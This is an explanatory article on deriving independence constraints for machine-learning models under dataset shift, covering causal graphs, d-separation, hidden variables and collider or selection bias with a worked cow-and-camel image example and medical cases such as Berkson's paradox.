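# Deriving independence constraints under dataset shift with d-separation and collider bias

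## What dataset shift is and why independence matters

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later applied to. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) gives the usual definition, which is that the two datasets have different joint distributions of features and labels. Features are the model's inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a label is the answer the model has to predict. Dataset shift may occur when a hospital gets a new scanner or a wildlife survey moves its cameras to another valley.

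Models can do very well on their training data and fail badly after such a change. Tasche (2026) adds in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that nobody can meaningfully predict the labels in the new data without some assumption about the nature of the shift. A causal graph, a drawing of what influences what, is one way to write down these assumptions. We can apply a rule called d-separation to the graph to find which variables must be independent of which others, and then use these independences to constrain the model during training.

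### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem

Developers usually estimate a model's accuracy on cases kept out of training. Statistical learning theory supports this practice with bounds on how far the error on new cases can exceed the error on the training cases. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that these bounds depend on the assumption that all cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A random held-out set meets that assumption by construction. It therefore shares every accidental regularity of the training set, and a model that exploits those regularities has a higher measured accuracy as a result.

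The held-out score also does not single out one model. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) point out that many distinct predictors may perform well on the same held-out data. Some of them rely on a shortcut, a feature that is easy to represent and is correlated with the label in the training data but not in all other data.

Image backgrounds are the standard example. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image tagger recognised cows in an Alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence, but did not include "cow" among its top five tags for cows on a beach. They then measured the effect using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it both there and at nine new locations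 in the same region. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them rose slightly, from about 2.2 to 2.4. So either the background left inside the box still mattered, or something else about the location did, such as its lighting or camera.

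In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately built the association into their Waterbirds data set, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of water or land. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images but only 50% of the validation and test images. A network with standard training classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, weighted by the training mix, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. Just 56 of the 4,795 training images, about 1%, show a waterbird on land, so errors on that group have little effect on the average.

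Newer models still have this problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text, on Waterbirds without training them on the bird images. CLIP's accuracy was 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group, while SigLIP 2's was 72.4% and 50.9%. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure in which models that answer questions about pictures report absent objects, partly because those objects usually appear with the background shown.

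However, we cannot tell what caused a fall in accuracy from the fall alone. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises a benchmark of animals on unusual backgrounds because lower accuracy there may reflect confusion between similar species as well as reliance on the background. The same problem arises in *WildIng*, where Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted a version of CLIP to African camera-trap images. It scored 84.77% on African data and 16.17% on American data, but the species differ between the continents too. To attribute a failure to one of several changes, we need to know how the data were generated.

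### Marginal and conditional independence

The running example is an invented classifier that sorts photographs of cows and camels. X is the image and Y is the label, "cow" or "camel", which an annotator assigned after looking at the animal. The background A, grass or sand, is an *attribute*, a property that affects the input but should not affect the prediction. The animal's shape, X_c, stands for the *causal features*, the part of the input that causes the label. They are unobserved because the data contain pixels but no column for shape. These terms come from *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022).

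Suppose that half the animals are cows and that annotators get one label in ten wrong. The dataset's creator then pastes each animal onto a background chosen according to its label, much as in Waterbirds. Grass goes behind 90% of the images labeled "cow", and sand goes behind 90% of those labeled "camel". The expected counts for 1,000 photographs are as follows (dividing by 1,000 gives probabilities).

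| Label Y | Shape X_c | Grass | Sand | Share on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | cow | 405 | 45 | 90% |
| cow | camel | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| camel | cow | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| camel | camel | 45 | 405 | 10% |
| either | cow | 410 | 90 | 82% |
| either | camel | 90 | 410 | 18% |

Two variables are *marginally independent* if knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, that is, if P(a, b) = P(a)P(b) for all values a and b. Shape and background are not marginally independent, because 82% of the cow shapes in the whole collection appear on grass, compared with only 18% of the camel shapes.

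Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if they are independent within every group of cases that share a value of the third, so that P(a, b | c) = P(a | c)P(b | c). Shape and background are conditionally independent given the label, which is usually written X_c ⊥ A | Y. Among photographs labelled "cow", 90% have a grass background whether the animal is a cow or a mislabelled camel, and among those labelled "camel", 10% do for both shapes. Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent, which is the source of most mistakes in this subject.

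### Causal graphs and the factors that change

The table came from a recipe, and a causal graph is a way to draw the recipe. It is a directed graph without cycles (a DAG, for directed acyclic graph) in which an arrow from one variable to another means direct causal influence. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. If no hidden common causes are missing from the graph, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

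P(v1, ..., vn) = product over i of P(vi | parents of vi)

Each factor is a mechanism, a separate process that produces one variable from its direct causes. The photo example has the arrows X_c → Y, X_c → X and A → X, because the annotator looks at the shape, and shape and background together determine the pixels. In the pasted collection there is also an arrow Y → A. The factorisation is then

P(X_c, Y, A, X) = P(X_c) P(Y | X_c) P(A | Y) P(X | X_c, A)

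and the first cell of the table is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. In ordinary photographs, which nobody pasted together, background and label go together for some other reason. The first three arrows stay the same in every version of the example, but the reason for the link between A and Y varies, and the correct constraint varies with it.

The causal factorisation of a joint distribution differs from the many other possible factorisations because its factors can change separately. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be much the same in both, since the same physics produces it. If one instead factorises into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude at a given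 temperature, both factors will generally differ between the countries, even though only the mechanism that determines altitude differs.

On this view a dataset shift is always a change in at least one causal factor. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen also conjecture that small shifts usually leave most factors unchanged, but no theorem guarantees this for a particular application. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) makes a narrower, better-supported claim that the distribution of a variable given all its parents stays fixed under arbitrary shifts in the other variables, provided that its own mechanism does not shift. Conditioning on all the parents matters because if the graph omits a cause of Y, the distribution of Y given the remaining causes may well change.

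An *environment* is a source of data, such as a hospital, a year or a website, and the environment variable E records the source. In the graph, E has arrows into the variables whose mechanisms differ between sources. If two websites paste backgrounds by different rules but have equally careful annotators, E has an arrow into A but not into Y. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) calls this approach to shift proactive because it marks in advance which mechanisms can change. Most earlier methods were reactive and needed unlabelled data from the new setting before they could adjust the model.

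### A predictor whose risk stays the same

If the second website reverses the pasting rule, so that only 10% of its "cow" images have grass behind the animal, only the factor P(A | Y) changes. A model that uses only shape is right 90% of the time on both websites. A model that uses only background is also right 90% of the time on the first website, so the two models are equally accurate on held-out photographs from there, but it is right only 10% of the time on the second.

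Training on the first website will tend to produce a model in between. Neural networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Because of the annotators' errors, the background holds information about the label beyond what the shape provides. A cow shape is labelled "cow" in 405 of 410 cases on grass, but in only 45 of 90 on sand. So the model with the lowest loss uses both shape and background. The next table gives the loss (with natural logarithms) of four models, each fitted to the first website, as the share of backgrounds that match the label falls from 90% to 10%. It assumes that a model can read shape and background perfectly from the pixels.

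| Model uses | 90% match (training) | 50% match | 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape and background | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| background only | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| shape only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| neither (always 50%) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The risk of a predictor g under a distribution P is its expected loss, R_P(g) = E[ℓ(g(X), Y)], where ℓ is the loss on one case. Makar and colleagues call a predictor *risk-invariant* if its risk is the same for every P in a stated family of distributions, and optimal if it has the lowest risk of all risk-invariant predictors. The family here contains every distribution obtained by changing P(A | Y) while keeping P(X_c), P(Y | X_c) and P(X | X_c, A) fixed. A model that always answers 50% is risk-invariant but useless. The optimality requirement excludes it, and the model to aim for is the shape-only model.

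On the training distribution, the model that ignores the background has a loss of 0.33, against 0.18 for the model that also uses it, so the second model is better if the pasting rule is certain never to change. The size of the gap depends on how well the causal features determine the label. Makar and colleagues focus on settings where a robust predictor could, in principle, match the best possible performance on the training distribution, and they observe that networks may still use the shortcut in those settings.

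A developer cannot feed X_c to the model because it is unobserved, but can control the *representation* φ(X), which the model computes from the input and bases its prediction on. Kaur and colleagues therefore use the graph to find the independences that X_c satisfies and require φ(X) to satisfy them too. In the pasted collection, X_c is independent of A given Y, so among images labeled "cow", φ(X) should have the same distribution on grass as on sand, which rules out a representation that encodes the background.

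They prove that such constraints are necessary in graphs where X_c consists of all the parents of Y, and X_c and A both cause X. A predictor that violates one of them has a higher risk under some distribution in the family than under the others. The constraints are not sufficient, because the data do not identify X_c. A constant representation satisfies all of them, so training has to combine the constraint with the ordinary loss.

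Sometimes one can build the independence into the data instead. Zaazou and Thomas pasted cut-out objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds and trained the image encoder to map every version of an object to the same point. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90%, even when the background matched the label in every image used to train the final classifier. But few attributes are as easy to swap as a background, and one still has to know which attribute to randomise.

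### The order of the work

Kaur and colleagues' procedure has two phases, deriving the constraints and applying them. Both depend on decisions about the graph, and the result needs testing, so the whole task has six steps.

1. Draw the causal graph of the process that produced the data, including the variables that nobody recorded.
2. Mark selection. If some cases had a better chance than others of entering the data set, add a variable S with arrows from whatever decided this. The data contain only cases with S = 1.
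3. Mark the shift, by adding E with arrows into the variables whose mechanisms may differ in deployment.
4. Derive the independences that X_c satisfies, by applying d-separation to the graph with S and E in place.
5. Impose the same independences on φ(X) during training.
6. Check the graph's implications against the data, and check the trained model on data in which the link between A and Y is different.

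## How to read independences off a causal graph

The d-separation rule determines whether two variables are independent given a set of others. It needs only the arrows of the graph, so one can apply it before collecting any data. Most of the theory comes from conference papers of 1988 to 1998, several of which are dated 2013 because they went online that year.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A *path* is a sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Where a path passes through a variable, the arrows on either side can form a chain, a fork or a collider.

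In a *chain*, both arrows point the same way, as in X_c → Y → A in the pasted collection of photographs. The ends of a chain are usually dependent, but conditioning on the middle variable makes them independent. The creator of the collection chose each background using only the label, so P(a | x_c, y) = P(a | y), and shape and background were dependent in the collection as a whole but independent given the label.

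A *fork* is a common cause, with arrows out to both sides. Ordinary photographs of cows and camels probably contain one. The region R where the photographer worked affects both which animal appears and what ground it stands on, so X_c ← R → A. Here too the ends are dependent, and conditioning on the middle makes them independent, because P(x_c, a | r) = P(x_c | r)P(a | r).

At a *collider* two arrowheads meet, as they do at the image X in X_c → X ← A, and conditioning has the opposite effect. If shape and background had no other link, their joint probability would be

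P(x_c, a) = P(x_c) P(a) × [sum over x of P(x | x_c, a)] = P(x_c) P(a)

because the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. Shape and background would therefore be independent. For one particular image x there is no sum, and the factor P(x | x_c, a) stays in the formula. It depends on both variables and usually ties them together.

*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a wet pavement, which either rain or a broken pipe can cause. By themselves, the two causes are independent. But someone who sees the wet pavement and then learns that a pipe broke has less reason to believe it rained. The same is true of someone who knows only that a passer-by slipped on the pavement, since slipping is an effect of the wet pavement and therefore evidence for it. So conditioning on a descendant of a collider (any variable reachable from it by following arrows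 forwards) also creates dependence.

### The definition

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, combine these cases into one definition. Let J, K and Z be sets of variables with no members in common, where Z is the conditioning set and may be empty. A path between a member of J and a member of K is open given Z if

- every collider on the path is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and
- every other variable between the two ends is outside Z.

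Otherwise Z blocks the path. Z *d-separates* J from K if it blocks every path between them, and if even one path is open, J and K are *d-connected*. A single blocking variable is enough to close a path, however long it is. Geiger and his co-authors also show that we can ignore paths that visit a variable twice, because whenever such a path is open there is an open path without the loop. (Older papers call an open path an "active trail" and a collider a "head-to-head node".)

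Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path. If the pixels X determine the size F of the image file, X is a collider on the path X_c → X ← A between shape and background, but the middle of a chain on the path A → X → F between background and file size. Conditioning on X opens the first path and closes the second.

### Checking path by path

Adding the region and the file size to the photo example gives a graph of six variables with these arrows:

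R → X_c, R → A, X_c → Y, X_c → X, A → X, X → F

Suppose we want to know when the label Y is independent of the background A. The only arrow that touches Y comes from X_c, so both paths between Y and A pass through X_c: Y ← X_c ← R → A and Y ← X_c → X ← A.

| Conditioning set | Path through R | Path through X | Y and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | open | blocked at X | connected |
| R | blocked at R | blocked at X | separated |
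| R, X | blocked at R | open | connected |
| R, F | blocked at R | open | connected |
| R, F, X_c | blocked at R and X_c | blocked at X_c | separated |

Without any conditioning, label and background are linked through the region R. Conditioning on R closes that path, and the other path stays blocked at X as long as we don't condition on X or its descendants. Also conditioning on the file size F opens the path through X, because F is a descendant of X, even though F is not on the path. Grass and woolly coats both make image files larger, so among photographs from one region, one with a large file and no grass is more likely to show a camel. Conditioning on every recorded variable to remove all unwanted dependence would therefore be a mistake.

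The same graph shows which constraint to put on the representation. Shape and background are linked by two paths, X_c ← R → A and X_c → X ← A. Conditioning on R blocks the first, and the collider X blocks the second, so shape and background are separated given R. They are not separated given Y, which lies on neither path. Conditioning on the label was correct in the pasted collection, but applying that constraint to ordinary photographs would require φ(X) to satisfy an independence that X_c lacks.

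### Checking by algorithm

Listing paths is error-prone in graphs with more than a few variables. *Independence properties of directed markov fields* (Lauritzen, Dawid and colleagues, 1990) gives an equivalent criterion. *Markov properties for directed graphs* (Lauritzen, 2009) presents it as a short procedure for deciding whether Z separates J from K.

1. Keep the variables in J, K and Z and all their ancestors, and discard the rest.
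2. Draw a line between any two remaining variables that share a child.
3. Replace every arrow with a plain line.
4. Delete the variables in Z, along with their lines.
5. Look for a connection between J and K. If there is none, Z separates them.

To check whether R separates Y from A, we keep Y, A, R and X_c and discard X and F, which are not ancestors of any of these. In the remaining graph, no two variables share a child, so replacing the arrows with plain lines gives only R–X_c, R–A and X_c–Y. Deleting R leaves A unconnected to Y, so R separates them.

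Y and A are no longer separated once we add F to the conditioning set. X is an ancestor of F, so all six variables stay. X_c and A are both parents of X, so step 2 draws a line between them. After we delete R and F, the path Y–X_c–A still connects Y and A. If we also condition on X_c, we delete the only line to Y, which separates Y and A again, in agreement with the table.

Step 1 removes colliders that do not affect the query, and step 2 adds a line around each one that remains. Some of the remaining colliders are ancestors of J or K but not of Z, and these block the path they are on. The extra line is still harmless there, because the arrows from the collider down to J or K already provide an open route.

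Instead of redrawing the graph, Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, moves an imaginary ball along the arrows in either direction. When the ball reaches a variable outside the conditioning set, it goes on to all the variable's parents and children if it came from a child, but only to the children if it came from a parent. When it reaches a variable in the conditioning set, it stops if it came from a child and bounces back to all the variable's parents if it came from a parent.

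If we condition on R and F, a ball that starts at Y goes to X_c and from there to both R, where it stops, and X. X passes it down to F, which bounces it back. Because the ball now arrives at X from a child, it can go up to A. If we had not conditioned on F, the ball would have found no further arrows to follow there and would never have reached A. The ball's rules therefore already account for a conditioned descendant opening the collider, so we don't need to search for descendants separately.

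A single run of Bayes-ball finds every variable that is separated from the starting point. Its running time is at most linear in the size of the graph, as is that of the earlier algorithm by Geiger and colleagues. The redrawing method can take time proportional to the square of the number of variables, but this hardly matters for graphs small enough to draw by hand. DAGitty, which runs in a web browser and as an R package, can also check for d-separation, as can the is_d_separator function in the Python library NetworkX and the dsep function in the R package bnlearn. The user supplies the arrows, the two variables or sets to compare, and the conditioning set.

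### What separation and connection guarantee

A distribution is compatible with a graph if it factorises into one term per variable given its parents, as in the photo example. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, proved that d-separation is sound, meaning that if the graph d-separates two sets of variables, they are independent in every compatible distribution. This holds whatever the shape of the distributions or the strength of the effects.

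Two sets of variables that are d-connected in a graph can still be independent in a particular distribution. Geiger and Pearl proved that at least one compatible distribution makes them dependent. d-separation is therefore complete, meaning that no other rule could derive further independences from the arrows alone. Geiger and Pearl also showed that every graph has a distribution with exactly the independences that d-separation gives, though other compatible distributions may have more.

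Deriving a constraint uses only soundness. If the graph is correct and separates X_c from A given R, the independence holds without any further assumption about the probabilities. The theorem does not establish whether the graph is correct. Adding an arrow never blocks an open path, as Verma and Pearl note in their proof, so an unnecessary arrow can hide a true independence but cannot imply a false one. Because a missing arrow can imply a false independence, it is safer to draw the arrow when in doubt, although a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences.

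### Faithfulness and exact cancellation

Completeness does not rule out independences that hold only for particular probabilities. Shachter describes a contest in which a player wins if two fair coins match. Both coins have arrows into the prize, yet seeing one coin leaves the chance of winning at 50%. If each coin landed heads 60% of the time, the chance of winning would be 60% after seeing a head and 40% after seeing a tail. Even with fair coins, seeing both reveals the result, so independence from each of two variables does not imply independence from the pair. However, a set that d-separates a variable from each of two others also d-separates it from both together.

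Effects along different paths can also cancel. Take three variables with arrows U → V, V → W and U → W, where U has variance 1 and the noise terms are independent, also with variance 1:

V = 0.8 U + noise_V

W = 0.75 V − 0.6 U + noise_W

The path through V contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = +0.6 to the effect of U on W, and the direct arrow contributes −0.6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

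W = (0.6 − 0.6) U + 0.75 noise_V + noise_W

U cancels out, so U and W are independent even though two open paths connect them. Conditioning on V removes the cancellation, because with V fixed, W falls by 0.6 for each unit increase in U.

*Faithfulness* is the assumption that there are no such coincidences, so the data contain no independences beyond those that d-separation gives. The usual defence is that such coincidences are infinitely rare. In the example, U and W are independent only if the direct effect c and the effects a and b along the other path satisfy c + ab = 0. The solutions form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values, and a surface has no volume. Meek (2013), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proved more generally that, for discrete variables, every independence the graph does not imply requires the parameters to solve a polynomial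 equation that most values do not solve. If we draw the parameters at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of an unfaithful result is therefore zero. Earlier work had established the same for linear models with normally distributed noise.

Boeken, Forré and Mooij extended this to all distributions compatible with a given graph, whatever their form, in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024). They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. By this measure, every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and a faithful distribution stays faithful under small enough changes.

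These results are less reassuring for finite samples. If the direct effect in the example were −0.5, the distribution would be faithful, but the correlation between U and W would be only about 0.08. The typical sampling error of a correlation in a sample of 100 cases is about 0.1, so the dependence would be very hard to detect. Meek himself concluded that near violations of faithfulness are the interesting problem for anyone working with a sample.

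The argument from rarity also assumes that nobody chose the parameters, which is sometimes false. Boeken and colleagues mention a thermostat that turns up the heating when someone opens a window, so that opening the window has no net effect on the room's temperature. Likewise, if a website's dataset is balanced so that background matches label exactly half the time, the two are independent there, although a graph that covers this website and the others needs the arrow Y → A.

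Deterministic relations can also create extra independences. If annotators never made mistakes, every image labelled "cow" would show a cow. Shape would not vary within a label, so it would be independent of the background given the label even in ordinary photographs, where the graph connects them. Verma and Pearl describe an extension of d-separation that also blocks a path at any variable that the conditioning set determines.

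When deriving constraints, we need faithfulness mainly for inferences in the other direction. We must assume it to conclude that a constraint is wrong because a path is open, or that an arrow is absent because the data show an independence. Boeken and colleagues add that no test can establish faithfulness if nothing is known about the graph.

### Hidden variables

X_c has no column in the data. d-separation still applies to a graph that contains it, but nobody can condition on it, so the last row of the table above is true and yet no one can test it. For the relations among recorded variables, one can remove the hidden ones from the drawing. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, describe the procedure, which they call latent projection. It keeps the recorded variables and draws

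- an arrow from one to another if a directed path leads there through hidden variables only, and
- a two-headed arrow (↔) between them if a path connects them through hidden variables that are not colliders on it, with arrowheads at both ends.

The resulting *mixed graph* can have both a one-headed and a two-headed arrow between the same two variables. We read it using the definition of d-separation, counting both ends of a two-headed arrow as arrowheads. This rule is usually called m-separation, although Lauritzen uses that name for the redrawing procedure above. Richardson and his co-authors show that the mixed graph has the same separations among the recorded variables as the original graph.

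In the photo example, removing X_c gives R → Y, R → X and Y ↔ X, alongside the existing R → A, A → X and X → F. Conditioning on R blocks every path between Y and A that passes through R. The only other path, Y ↔ X ← A, is blocked because two arrowheads meet at X, so Y and A are separated given R. Also conditioning on F, a descendant of X, opens this path and connects Y and A. Both results match the earlier ones.

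If nobody recorded the region R either, every variable between Y and A on the path Y ← X_c ← R → A is hidden. The projection therefore contains Y ↔ A, and no set of recorded variables separates the label from the background. No such set separates X_c from A either, since only R blocks the path X_c ← R → A. The graph then yields no constraint of this kind that a developer could impose, however many photographs there are. This is a good reason to draw the graph before deciding which information to record.

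The effect of removing a hidden variable also depends on its position in the graph. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) points out that removing an intermediate variable leaves an ordinary causal graph, while removing a common cause does not. X_c is both an intermediate variable between R and Y and a common cause of Y and X. The paper examines how such removals affect the stability of causal relations across environments, which, as noted earlier, can fail when the graph omits a cause.

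Hidden variables also produce testable constraints that are not independences. Richardson and colleagues discuss a graph with a hidden variable U and recorded variables V1 to V4, whose arrows are U → V2, U → V4, V1 → V2, V1 → V3, V2 → V3 and V3 → V4. It implies no independence among the four recorded variables, marginal or conditional. Nevertheless, in every compatible distribution the quantity

sum over v2 of P(v4 | v1, v2, v3) P(v2 | v1)

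has the same value for every v1. It is the distribution that V4 would have, given V1, in an experiment that fixed V3 from outside. Such an experiment removes the arrows into V3, and the only remaining path from V1 to V4 runs through the collider V2. An analyst who tested only for independences would find nothing to check in this graph.

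## What conditioning on a collider or a selected sample does

In this example, let A and B be two fair coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Someone tosses both many times but records only the tosses with at least one head. The recorded tosses are equally likely to show both heads, only A heads, or only B heads. If B landed heads, A is as likely to be heads as tails, so P(A=1 | B=1) = 1/2. If B landed tails, A must have landed heads for the toss to be recorded, so P(A=1 | B=0) = 1. The coins are therefore dependent in the records, even though neither affects the other.

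The graph for this is A → S ← B, where the sample-selection variable S is 1 if the toss is in the records and 0 otherwise. S is a collider, and the records contain only cases with S = 1, as does any dataset selected from a larger pool. Such data give access only to P(v | S = 1), where v stands for all the recorded variables (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014, *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*). Because the rows with S = 0 are missing, the analyst can't avoid conditioning on S, so S belongs in the conditioning set of every d-separation query about the data. If the sample is random, conditioning on S makes no difference, since S then has no arrows coming in.

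Selection often depends on the collider only indirectly. Suppose the recorder writes down 90% of the tosses with at least one head and 30% of the tosses with none. S is now a descendant of the collider "at least one head". Among the recorded tosses, P(A=1 | B=1) is still 1/2, but P(A=1 | B=0) is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The dependence is weaker than before, and it would vanish only if the recorder wrote down both kinds of toss at the same rate. Evaluations that keep only a language model's correct answers can also select on a common effect.

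### How the selection rule determines the size of the effect

In the photo example, suppose the dataset's creator pastes 1,000 animals onto backgrounds at random, and each combination of shape and background occurs 250 times. A website then keeps only the images with enough visual contrast. Whether an image is kept (S) depends on its pixels X, which are a collider between shape and background.

We can measure the resulting dependence with the *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Here the odds ratio is the odds of grass among cow shapes divided by the odds of grass among camel shapes. It equals 1 if shape and background are independent. The table compares two selection rules.

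| | Cow, grass | Cow, sand | Camel, grass | Camel, sand | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| Rule 1: probability of keeping | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Rule 1: images kept | 200 | 125 | 125 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Rule 2: probability of keeping | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rule 2: images kept | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 1 |

Selection multiplies the count of each kind of image by the probability of keeping that kind, so the odds ratio in the sample is the original odds ratio times the odds ratio of the keeping probabilities. Under rule 1, a cow shape adds 0.3 to the probability of keeping an image, and so does grass. The odds ratio of the keeping probabilities is (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64, and 62% of the cow shapes in the sample are on grass, compared with 71% of the camel shapes. Under rule 2, a cow shape doubles the probability of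 keeping an image, and so does grass. The odds ratio of the keeping probabilities is (0.4 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 1, and two thirds of each shape are on grass.

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for two independent causes of selection. If their joint effect on the probability of selection is the product of their separate effects, they remain unassociated in the sample. They become negatively associated if the joint effect is smaller than the product, and positively associated if it is larger.

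A product rule can arise from two separate filters, one that depends only on the animal and one that depends only on the background. The graph then needs two selection variables, one with an arrow from X_c and the other with an arrow from A. Neither is a collider, and d-separation correctly gives independence. If a single filter happens to follow a product rule, its selection variable is a collider, and the independence is one that the graph does not imply and faithfulness rules out. It also holds only among the images that the filter kept. Under rule 2, the discarded images have an odds ratio of (0.6 × 0.9)/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.84.

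The same multiplication applies if the variables were dependent before selection. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives a worked example with hospitalisation and death. A database includes 20% of survivors outside hospital, 40% of hospitalised survivors, 40% of deaths outside hospital and 70% of deaths in hospital. These probabilities have an odds ratio of 0.88. Multiplying the population odds ratio of 0.375 by 0.88 gives 0.33 in the database, so the association looks stronger than it is. But the risk ratio, the probability of death among hospitalised patients divided by the probability among the others, moves from 0.75 to 0.81, which makes the association look weaker.

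For the cows and camels, rule 1 changes which constraint is correct. Before selection, shape was independent of background, so the marginal constraint on φ(X) was right. In the selected images, shape and background are dependent, so a model trained to satisfy that constraint would have to discard or distort some information about shape. The label-conditional constraint has the same problem, because Y is not on the path that selection opened. The creator assigned backgrounds at random, but this did not prevent the dependence because the images were filtered afterwards. Bareinboim et al. likewise point out that randomising an experiment does not remove selection bias.

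If the website published the probability of keeping each kind of image, a developer could weight each image by one over that probability. The 200 images of cows on grass would then count as 200/0.8 = 250, and every other combination would also return to 250. This method, called *inverse probability weighting*, requires every kind of case to have some chance of entering the sample. Griffith and colleagues stress that the selected data alone cannot confirm that this requirement is met or that the model used to estimate the probabilities is correct.

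Without known probabilities, one can still put a limit on the bias. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, consider an exposure and a second factor that both affect a collider, where the second factor also affects the outcome. Let r1 be the number by which this factor multiplies the risk of the outcome, and r2 the number by which it multiplies the probability of the collider. Conditioning on the collider can inflate the risk ratio between exposure and outcome by at most

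r1 r2 / (r1 + r2 − 1)

computed once among the exposed and once among the unexposed, with the two results multiplied together. If r1 and r2 are 2 in both groups, the limit is about 1.8. If they are 4, it is 5.2. If either is 1 in both groups, it is exactly 1, since a path with a missing link carries no bias. The simulations in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox* agree that the bias is substantial only if the exposure's effect on selection and both effects of the second factor are strong.

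The size of the bias also depends on the collider's position. Banack and colleagues report that the bias is typically below 5% when the collider shares one cause with the exposure and another with the outcome, but neither exposure nor outcome affects it directly. The bias can reach 10–25% if those causes interact or are very common. An open path in the graph is therefore a reason to estimate the dependence, which may be too small to matter.

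### Berkson's hospital

The best-known example, *Berkson's paradox*, is older than causal graphs. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, warned against using hospital patients to study whether two conditions are associated. He considered diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Even if the two are unrelated in the general population, they can be negatively associated among patients, because a patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, which may well be cholecystitis.

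Suppose two diseases are independent in the population, so the odds ratio between them is 1. Over a year, each disease alone would send 20% of the people who have it to hospital, other causes would send 5% of everyone, and all these causes act independently. The probability of admission is then 5% for people with neither disease, 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24% for people with one, and 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 39.2% for people with both. Among the patients admitted, the odds ratio between the diseases is (0.392 × 0.05)/(0.24 × 0.24) = 0.34.

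*An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* attributes the bias to this "probabilistic union" of admission rates. Either disease alone can cause the admission of a patient who has both, so the joint admission probability is lower than the product rule requires. To follow that rule, people with both diseases would need an admission probability of 0.24²/0.05, which is 115%. The diseases remain independent among people who stay at home, because those people must escape every cause of admission and their probabilities of doing so follow a product rule.

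*Beyond Berkson (2025)* proves that adding a third disease can turn the induced association from negative to positive. This cannot happen if the third disease is independent of each of the other two and of having at least one of them. Knowing that a path is open is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the bias.

### Selection bias in medical records

Most demonstrations of collider bias use hypothetical data or simulations, because the observations that would reveal the bias are missing. Ueland, Basnet and colleagues could measure it in *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (2026) because their hospital's records included both selected and unselected patients. They studied tears of the rotator cuff, a group of tendons around the shoulder, and compared patients who had a tear (cases) with patients who did not (controls).

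Some researchers argue that controls should have had a scan, to make sure that they have no tear. But doctors order shoulder scans for people with shoulder symptoms, which can come from a tear or from another shoulder condition. The scan is therefore a descendant of a collider:

type 1 diabetes → other shoulder conditions → symptoms ← tear, with symptoms → scan

Requiring a scan fills the control group with people who have other shoulder conditions, some of which are more common in people with diabetes. About 3% of the cases had type 1 diabetes whether or not the design required scans. Among the controls, the share was 4% with the requirement and 1% without it, compared with less than 1% nationally. The odds ratio between diabetes and tears was 0.92 in the design that required scans, and 2.19 and 2.09 in the two that did not.

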